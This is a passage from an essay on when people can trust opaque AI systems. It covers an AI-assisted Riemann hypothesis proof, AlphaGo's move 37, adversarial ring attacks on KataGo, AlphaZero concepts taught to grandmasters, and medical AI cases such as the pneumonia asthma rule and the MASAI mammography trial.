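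On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions, which complicates the idea that understanding has to come before further progress. Applying reasons to new cases is part of understanding them, and the company had apparently done this within nine days, before any complete human account existed. The extension is less secure than the original because it depends on three extra axioms, which are supposed to express theorems from the published literature. Root.cz noted on 1 December that somebody still had to confirm that the axioms match those theorems exactly. A kernel cannot check this match, which raises Buzzard's question about statements again.

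The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, accepts a solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying publication, survived at least two years after that, and won general acceptance among mathematicians. Normally the publication must be a refereed journal of international standing, though the institute's board can relax this on the advice of its scientific advisers. In early December the institute moved the hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to a list of "active" ones, according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. No journal had yet published a full account, so the two-year period had not begun.

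*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told BBC News that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The waiting period makes sense for a proof that experts have to read, because mistakes can take years to surface. It does little to make a kernel's check more reliable. Mathematicians may still need about two years to learn the argument, and Bridson said he expected understanding to take time, although the prize conditions do not require anyone to understand the proof. General acceptance used to be a sign that enough experts had followed a proof, but much of the acceptance of this one came within a day, before any expert had followed it.

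## Go and chess programs stronger than any human player

A move in Go has no equivalent of the files that let anyone recheck Alpöge's proof. People can see who wins, but the result depends on the whole game, and a player deciding whether to trust a program's recommendation needs to know whether that particular move is correct.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won eighteen world titles. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo won the first game, and on the 37th move of the second it placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white one. Players had long taught that a stone so far from the edge lets the opponent take too much territory between it and the edge.

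Commentators found AlphaGo's move 37 very strange, and many thought it was a mistake, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, wrote "Here?!" in his notes. He later called the move "an invisible net across the board". After the match, he looked at AlphaGo's data and found that its search had favoured a different move until Lee played move 36. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played move 37.

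That figure is an estimate of how likely a person was to play the move, not of how good the move was. It came from a network in AlphaGo that had learned from records of human games, and the search used this network's predictions to decide which moves to examine first. The program then tried out continuations and scored them, partly with a second network that estimated the chance of winning and partly by playing quick simulated games to the end. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the move must have scored very highly to overcome such a low starting probability.

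AlphaGo's win is weak evidence that move 37 was sound. Suppose AlphaGo would have won 90 per cent of the time after a sound move and 80 per cent of the time after a slightly bad one. By Bayes' rule, the win multiplies the odds that the move was sound by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. A win is stronger evidence against a blunder that would normally lose the game, but few people would have thought AlphaGo had made one.

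Lee's only win shows that a game's result can be misleading. Google estimated that his 78th move in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, and professionals called it "God's Touch". But in June 2016 Aja Huang of DeepMind said that the team had since fixed a weakness in AlphaGo, and that the corrected program kept its advantage after the same move. If so, move 78 won because AlphaGo answered it badly. A member of the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto that it is generally hard to tell which moves in Go are decisive.

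In principle, every move in Go is either correct or a mistake. The game is finite, so with perfect play from any position one side must win, and a mistake is a move that turns a won position into a lost one. But there are about 10^172 possible positions, far too many for any computer to work through, so exact answers are known only for simple cases such as some endgames. *Analyzing KataGo*, a thesis, compares the strongest publicly available Go program with a solver that plays such endgames perfectly. KataGo succeeded in 90.8 per cent of its matches against the solver. A program can therefore be far stronger than any human over a whole game and still make mistakes in a part of the game where perfect play is known.

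Players also use a looser standard, by which the best move is the one most likely to beat a particular opponent. The American Go teacher Nate Morse explains to Lantz in *go lives* that KataGo has a separate mode for games in which a weaker opponent gets a head start. Its developers trained this mode by matching a version that searched deeply against one that searched less. In this mode KataGo makes aggressive moves that it would avoid against an equal, because a weaker opponent is unlikely to refute them.

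The best evidence for move 37 comes from later programs. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange. KataGo is stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo and was built by a different team, so its agreement is some evidence that the move was good. But it works in a similar way, with a neural network guiding a search, so it may share some of AlphaGo's mistakes. People who now say that move 37 was good are largely relying on programs' evaluations.

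### When to give up one's own move

The gap between programs and human players has grown since 2016. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, but only with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points at the start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him saying he still could not be confident of beating it consistently with that handicap. Morse notes that the organisers had turned off some of KataGo's handicap features, and that most professionals lose about nine games in ten when another program, FineArt, gives them the same handicap.

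Morse thinks Shin was better than KataGo at *reading*, which means working out a sequence of moves in one's head, but that KataGo has a great advantage in evaluating the positions that result. Shin might read two lines to the end and see that he was ahead in both, but be unable to say whether he was ahead by seven points or nine. A human can follow a line that the program suggests, but has no comparable way to check its evaluation of the position the line leads to.

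According to *preemptionism*, a player who disagrees with the program about a move should follow the program. Linda Zagzebski developed this view from Joseph Raz's work on authority. It holds that when a source is much more reliable than you are, its verdict should replace your own reasons instead of being weighed with them. The main argument is based on track records. If the source is right more often than you, you will be right most often by always agreeing with it. Critics including Jennifer Lackey and Christoph Jäger hold the *total evidence view*, that people should weigh an authority's verdict together with everything else they know. Lange (2025) defends a version of the total evidence view for AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*.

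A simple calculation shows how much is at stake between them. Suppose exactly one of two moves is right. The program picks it 95 per cent of the time and the player 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Player right | Player wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program right | 66.5% | 28.5% |
| Program wrong | 3.5% | 1.5% |

If only two moves are available, the player and the program agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68 per cent of the time. When they agree, their choice is right in 66.5/68 of cases, or about 98 per cent. They disagree the other 32 per cent of the time, and the program is then right in 28.5/32 of cases, or about 89 per cent.

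A player who always follows the program will therefore be right 95 per cent of the time. A player who overrules it in a random quarter of their disagreements will be right less than 89 per cent of the time, because each override is far more likely to replace a good move with a bad one than the reverse. So the preemptionists are correct about the choice of move.

They are less convincing about confidence. A player who disregards his own opinion will be 95 per cent sure every time, when he should be 98 per cent sure if he agrees with the program and only 89 per cent sure if he disagrees. The risk of error is five times as high after a disagreement. This does not matter if he must choose between the two moves immediately, but a player with time to spare, or a program that can search for longer, should spend the extra effort on the disagreements.

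Several less reliable opinions can also outweigh a more reliable one. If three independent players, each right 70 per cent of the time, all reject the program's move, the program is still about 60 per cent likely to be right. If a fourth joins them, that falls to 39 per cent, and it is better to side with the humans. This calculation does not apply to the commentators who doubted move 37, because their doubts were not independent in Goldman's sense. They had all learned from the same tradition, and Fan Hui told Google Arts & Culture that the move "goes against all conventional teaching".

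Critics of preemptionism worry about more than accuracy. Lackey argues that it can trap people who grew up trusting a bad authority, because they have given up the reasons that might have shown them their mistake. Jäger objects that it cuts people off from the grounds of their own beliefs. Lange thinks both problems are worse with AI, because people see no hesitation or slips in reasoning from an opaque program, and may assume that a program with an excellent record has already accounted for whatever they have noticed.

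Lange's own rule is to defer to a well-tested system unless one of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemptionism than it may sound. The user ordinarily does what the program recommends, and a preemptionist could accept the first two conditions as reasons to doubt that the program is an authority on the question at all. In the calculation, they are reasons to doubt the figure of 95 per cent. When the player and the program prefer different moves, the player should follow whichever is more often right *on positions of that kind*. A player who is right 70 per cent of the time should overrule the program only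 where its accuracy falls below 70 per cent.

The fourth condition goes further by letting a user overrule a system that is generally reliable on that kind of question. It may apply even in Go, where the program has the whole board as its input and no player can know a relevant fact that it lacks. A program can still fail to make proper use of the information it has, as KataGo's users found out in 2022.

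### Rings of stones

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and professionals had used it for practice and analysis since 2019. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves in those games, and while planning a move it could query KataGo's network to predict the reply.

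A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing while it was behind on points under the rules used for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo with its search turned off, using 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

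Another attacker, trained against this protected version, found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Against the original, unprotected KataGo, this attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 *visits* per move. (A visit is one pass of the search through the tree of possible moves, and 4,096 are enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans.) More searching helped, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer.

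The attacking program was a poor Go player that amateurs beat easily, yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost its ring of stones. A human in the same position would have seen the danger and saved the stones.

Humans could carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against KataGo and four other strong programs: ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

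KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions with these rings. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 of its games against one of the new networks. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against the new network at 4,096 visits.

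Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to fix the problem. They tested later KataGo networks that had gone through much more of the same training. They also put a KataGo network through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was at fault. New attacks beat all three. The table gives some results from both papers.

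| Version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
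| May 2024, still more training | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | new ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | ring from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |

After nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to any attacker that it had trained against, and attacks on the defended versions became less reliable when it searched more. But a new attacker won 81 per cent of its games after training with less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the version it beat. The "gift" attack exploited a rule against repeating earlier positions instead of using rings, and KataGo kept giving away two stones that it could not safely win back.

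Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, because a program that trains only against itself may never learn to assess positions that its own style of play doesn't produce. Nobody seems to have published a complete fix since. Morse said in August 2026 that enthusiasts still collect positions that KataGo misreads, mostly complicated fights over whether a group will survive, so that its developers can train it on them.

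These results show how an excellent record can mislead. Large rings presumably appeared so rarely in KataGo's ordinary games that losing every game with one would hardly have changed its overall results. But an opponent who can choose the position can create a large ring in every game. The wins that earned KataGo its reputation showed how well it played in the positions that arise when both sides try to play well, and people had no warning that these were a narrower class than all positions in Go.

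Suppose that in 2021 an amateur had seen that KataGo was about to lose one of these rings. Say that amateurs are right about such positions 90 per cent of the time and KataGo 10 per cent of the time. When they disagree, KataGo is right only about 1 per cent of the time. But an amateur who assumed that KataGo was right 95 per cent of the time, as it was in general, would have calculated a 68 per cent chance that it was right here and deferred to it.

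Lange's first three conditions would not have helped much. The position was an ordinary legal one, nobody had yet found that programs repeatedly made errors with rings, and other leading programs turned out to have the same weakness. General warnings are also hard to apply. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about training KataGo, lists large fights and unusual shapes as known weaknesses of Go programs, but a player cannot overrule KataGo every time a shape looks unusual.

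The amateur did have a reason that could be tested. Anyone can count the empty points around a group and play out the moves to see whether the opponent can fill them first. The commentators' doubts about move 37 rested on a general principle about the fifth line, which no short sequence of moves could have confirmed. A player who disagrees with a much stronger program should probably defer if he has only an impression, but not if he can point to a capture the program is about to allow. The fourth condition works best with testable reasons like that one.

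The failed defences raise a harder problem, which is how to tell whether a new case resembles those in a program's track record. KataGo could learn to handle one version of the ring and still lose to the next, even though the modified rings look much like the original to humans and are no harder to defend against. People judge resemblance by the features that matter to them. A program may sort positions by different features, so that it treats two positions quite differently even though they look identical to every expert.

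### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can reduce this dependence by learning what the program has learned, and to some extent they already have. The commentator Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of training with AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult for humans. Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, makes a similar point in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), citing a 2023 study which found that human play had improved under the influence of superhuman programs. Some of the improvement comes from memorisation. According to Morse, Shin played a long and difficult corner sequence perfectly in his second game against KataGo because he had memorised the answers from KataGo itself. But Morse also describes a more general lesson, that a player may break off a standard sequence at any point if something elsewhere on the board matters more.

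It would be convenient if another AI system could simply put a program's ideas into words. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested eight language models on this in chess. They gave each model positions that followed from a move preferred by Stockfish, the strongest chess program, and others that followed from a worse move. The model had to name a feature that the good positions had and the bad ones lacked. Many answers were useless, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which happened to fit the examples but had nothing to do with who was winning. (Press and Golubev left out positions with a forced checkmate, because there the winning line explains itself.)

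Press and Golubev scored each feature by how well it sorted new positions, including near misses in which a good line went wrong late. The best model averaged 17.3 per cent and the worst, Anthropic's Fable 5, 3.1 per cent. Fable 5 scored 29.6 per cent when it could first build a library of features and test them on 200,000 positions. Fifteen titled players preferred explanations from the improved method about 60 per cent of the time, although with only 232 comparisons the true figure could be 50. Even a good explanation of this kind justifies the move by identifying something it achieves. Press and Golubev do not claim that Stockfish chose the move for that reason.

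Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for the ideas inside the program instead, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025). They studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess without any human games. At each stage of evaluating a position, AlphaZero's network produces long lists of numbers. They assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so the further a position lies in that direction, the more of the idea it contains.

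To find such directions, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with a worse line from the same position. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers at the same step of the better and worse lines, they looked for a vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

The constraint requires the better line to contain at least as much of the idea as the other line throughout. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Making it small forces most entries to zero, which keeps out irrelevant features.

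A direction found this way might represent something every chess player already knows, or something of no use to anyone. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only those that contained information present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones. They also trained another network, which did not yet use the idea, on examples of it and tested whether the network then played better on new positions. For each remaining idea, they chose positions that illustrated it strongly and turned them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

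Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each first solved puzzles for three or four ideas, with four puzzles per idea. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's main lines of calculation, and nobody gave them a name or a verbal description for the idea. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same ideas. Converted from percentages into numbers of puzzles, the scores were:

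| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle AlphaZero, playing White, moved a bishop to g5, where Black could drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop would then retreat to e3, where the grandmaster had moved it directly. The only difference after the detour is that Black's pawn is on h6, which weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen and still stand better. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the detour "clever" and explained what was wrong with his own move. He had solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before seeing the analysis, and he solved two of four new ones afterward.

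This comes close to understanding as defined at the start, since the grandmaster could give the reason and use it in new cases. But the grandmasters did not learn every idea. Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about accepting a loss of material in return for space, but missed the solution to a later puzzle on the same idea. He had considered the right move and rejected it because he thought Black's reply would save the extra material. AlphaZero's analysis went further and showed that this reply left Black's rook badly placed.

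The sample is too small to show how well the method works. All four players improved, but one of them by only a single puzzle. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a change that large only a few per cent of the time, but answers from the same player on the same idea are not independent. The two tests used different puzzles, and the second set may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the task.

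An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Several grandmasters mentioned that move in their notes before choosing another, so the scores may understate what they learned. But a player who learned one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have scored just as well as one who learned a real insight. Someone would have to check the moves independently to tell which had happened, either with other programs or by working through the lines. Grandmasters can work through at least some of the lines themselves once they know the idea.

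## Medical AI whose predictions doctors cannot explain

A medical program can predict outcomes accurately and still give dangerous advice, because a doctor can treat a patient only once and nobody sees what the other decision would have led to. By contrast, a chess grandmaster who doubts a program's move can try both moves and follow the lines that result.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, involving several institutions, to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for people who are not very ill, safer. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk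 factors. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to try on patients, because of a rule they had seen in a less accurate model that people could read. The rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, the researchers asked the doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger to someone with pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

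Some invented numbers show where the mistake comes in. Suppose that 95 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 5 per cent of them die, and that 25 per cent of those who go home die. The death rate for all patients with asthma is then

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%.

About 11 per cent of all patients died in the data that Caruana and colleagues analysed, so a model that learned from a hospital like this would be right to rate patients with asthma, at 6 per cent, as safer than average. It would also pass a test on new patients from the same hospital, because doctors there would still be sending people with asthma to intensive care. But the 6 per cent is the death rate under the care that doctors already give. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs the death rate among patients who go home, which is 25 per cent. If the hospital started sending these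 patients home because of the model's prediction, the share going to intensive care would fall from 95 per cent towards 0, the death rate would climb towards 25 per cent, and the prediction would no longer be accurate.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients. They gave up on the networks because they could not tell what else needed removing. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, for example, a network might have learned to send pregnant women home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that they could find and change.

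Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to data on 14,199 of the patients with a type of model meant to be both accurate and readable. It calculates a patient's risk as

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a baseline, each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, each fⱼ is a curve that people can look at, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of facts. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and ten heat maps. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so making the model readable reduced its accuracy very little.

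The asthma pattern showed up again, along with two that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, which led them to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently the hospitals had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

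People can see what a readable model has learned, but they still have to judge whether the pattern is a safe basis for a decision. In this model cancer raises the risk and asthma lowers it, and both curves fit the data. The doctors objected to the asthma curve because of what they already knew about asthma, and they might have missed a misleading curve that agreed with medical opinion. Size can also make a model hard to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. To illustrate it, they showed the six most important terms for each of three patients.

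### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London thinks critics of opaque programs hold them to a standard that medicine does not meet. In "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019), he points out that doctors have often used treatments long before anyone knew how they worked. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and researchers still disagree about why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors were justified in using these drugs because patients who took them did better. London argues that where knowledge of causes is patchy, as it is in much of medicine, confirming a system's accuracy by testing matters more than being able to explain its results.

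Treatments that doctors think they understand can also kill patients if they haven't been tested. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that extra heartbeats after a heart attack often came before sudden death, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. It seemed reasonable that the drugs would prevent deaths, and many doctors prescribed them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

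Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls a position like London's the Validation View. On this view, clinicians may use an opaque program's output once the program has passed the safety and reliability tests required of drugs and devices. The asthma rule is not a counterexample, because the accuracy scores tested only the model's predictions, whereas a drug trial tests a decision. An equivalent trial would have meant choosing patients at random, sending home those the model rated as low-risk, and counting the deaths.

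Even a trial might have missed the problem. In a hypothetical trial with 10,000 patients in each group, 500 of them with asthma, the numbers above imply that 30 of the 500 would die under ordinary care and 125 would die if the model sent them all home, an increase of 95. If the model also lowered the death rate among the other 9,500 from 11 to 9 per cent, it would save 190 of them. Overall, 95 fewer patients would die, and the trial would look like a success unless someone checked the patients with asthma separately. Drug trials can hide harm in the same way, but researchers who know something about how a drug acts can often guess which patients to watch. Understanding is therefore useful even to someone who accepts the Validation View, because it helps people decide what to test.

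Holm's own objection is that doctors are supposed to make many decisions together with the patient, who needs enough information to weigh the options. Holm takes an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque program ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the program is very accurate, but not why it ranked this treatment first. Holm concludes that validation is not enough for such decisions, though it may be enough for some others.

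Holm is right that the woman needs more than a ranking, but she probably doesn't need an explanation of the program. She needs to know how likely she is to survive, and what her life would be like, under each treatment. A well-tested program could give her doctor some of those figures without an explanation of how it reached them. A ranking, however, also includes a judgement about how much a longer life is worth compared with the loss of both breasts. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about a program that recommends chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on assumptions about how much pain is tolerable or how much a patient values living longer, and neither doctor nor patient can find out what those assumptions are. An accuracy score can't show that they are right for a particular patient.

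### Testing a program by what happens to patients

A large Swedish trial of breast screening, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), is an example of how medical AI can be validated. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the normal procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI program was Transpara, version 1.7.0, made by ScreenPoint Medical (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). It scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

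In early results, AI-supported screening found 29 per cent more cancers and left radiologists with 44 per cent less reading to do, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and a woman who has one removed is harmed by treatment she didn't need. A patient who does well after an unnecessary operation looks the same as one whose life was saved by it, and Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment.

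The main outcome in MASAI was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Like the eclipse in Goldman's example, they eventually let people check a judgement that nobody could check at the time. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January:

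| | AI support | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether the interval-cancer rate with AI support was at most 20 per cent higher than with double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly succeeded, because the upper limit was below 1.20. But the interval also includes 1, meaning no difference, so AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12 per cent overstates the result. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI support and 93 with double reading. If the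 true ratio is 0.88, a trial would need roughly 570,000 women to have a 50 per cent chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, a difference of 76, while only about 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. Many of the remaining 65 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have done any harm. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers *in situ*, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

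MASAI supports London's position quite well. Nobody had to explain the program's scores, and the trial still gave good evidence that hospitals could drop the second reader for most mammograms without missing many more cancers. However, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show how well the program would do alone. It validated one version of the program, used by Swedish radiologists who knew how to read mammograms without it.

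### Computational reliabilism

A trial like MASAI takes years, and hospitals cannot run one for every program and every update. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has tried to work out what else could justify believing an opaque program's output. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), he and Formanek began with computer simulations and called their theory *computational reliabilism*.

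Durán and Formanek adapt the reliabilism of Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but a good cup from a bad machine gives little reason to expect another. Durán and Formanek say researchers are justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

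On Goldman's original theory the process only has to *be* reliable, and the believer need not have any reason to think so. Durán and Formanek find this unsatisfactory for science, because it makes no sense of the effort that researchers put into testing their methods. They therefore add that anyone who calls a method reliable should be able to give reasons, and that the methods which supply those reasons have to be reliable too. They name four sources of such reasons:

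- *Verification and validation.* Here verification has a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this subject: checking that the program correctly solves the equations its designers intended. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several models that differ in structure and see whether they all give the same result. If they do, the result is less likely to come from one model's simplifications.
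- *A history of successes and failures* with earlier programs and methods.
- *Expert knowledge*, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

A later version, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025), sorts the indicators into three types. The first concerns technical performance, such as accuracy and the ability to handle new kinds of data. The second concerns whether the program uses scientific concepts and theories properly. The third concerns what happens when other people examine the program through debate, replication and clinical trials, so MASAI would belong in this type.

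The second type is needed because a high score can be meaningless. Durán's example is a program, described by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang in 2016, that was supposed to tell criminals from other people by photographs of their faces and was right about 95 per cent of the time. It used no theory of why people commit crimes, so its accuracy showed only that it could match faces in one collection of photographs to faces in another. The pneumonia networks similarly scored well at predicting death, but "risk of death under the usual care" was the wrong concept for deciding whom to send home.

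In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine and argue that transparency cannot replace it, because transparency leads to a regress. Suppose that an opaque program A classifies skin lesions, and a second program P explains A's classifications. P might report that A classified a mole as a melanoma because of its size, shape and colour. A doctor needs some reason to believe this explanation, but P is also too complicated for the doctor to follow. A third program that explained P would raise the same problem. Durán and Jongsma conclude that P only moves the problem from one program to another.

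This is a good argument against trusting an explanation just because it looks convincing. It does not apply to the models that Caruana and colleagues built, because people can read their curves directly, without a second program. It is also an odd argument for a reliabilist to use. If doctors can be justified in believing A because A is reliable, they can be justified in believing P for the same reason, provided somebody has tested P. Where P highlights part of an image, the masking test from Peters's example would be a sufficient test.

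Computational reliabilism has its own regress because each method for showing reliability must also be reliable. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where that chain ends. In practice, it seems to end when people reach something they can check directly, such as whether a woman developed cancer within two years. Defenders of transparency can give the same answer.

Several philosophers published commentaries on Durán and Jongsma's 2021 paper. Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, objects that they conflate different kinds of opacity and so underrate some ways of making programs transparent. Véliz and colleagues find Durán and Jongsma inconsistent, because they write in one passage that computational reliabilism does not require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Véliz and colleagues also worry about complacency,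 because people tend to trust automated advice too much. Thomas Grote suggests that programs should report how uncertain their predictions are.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, welcome Grote's suggestion as one more indicator and say they never meant their list to be complete. They do not rank the indicators, which leaves a hospital with little guidance when indicators conflict. In the pneumonia project, for example, technical performance favoured the networks but the doctors' knowledge counted against them. Durán and Jongsma also stress that reliability does not settle what to do. A doctor may be justified in believing a program's diagnosis of cancer but not yet in giving chemotherapy.

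### One terrible mistake

Humphreys, who introduced the idea of epistemic opacity, came to think that reliabilism was the wrong theory for neural networks. He argued in a 2020 lecture, which Durán discusses, that the seriousness of a program's errors matters as well as their number. Suppose a program that identifies suspects from photographs is nearly always right, and then makes one outrageous mistake. Its success rate barely changes, but Humphreys thought people should stop regarding it as reliable.

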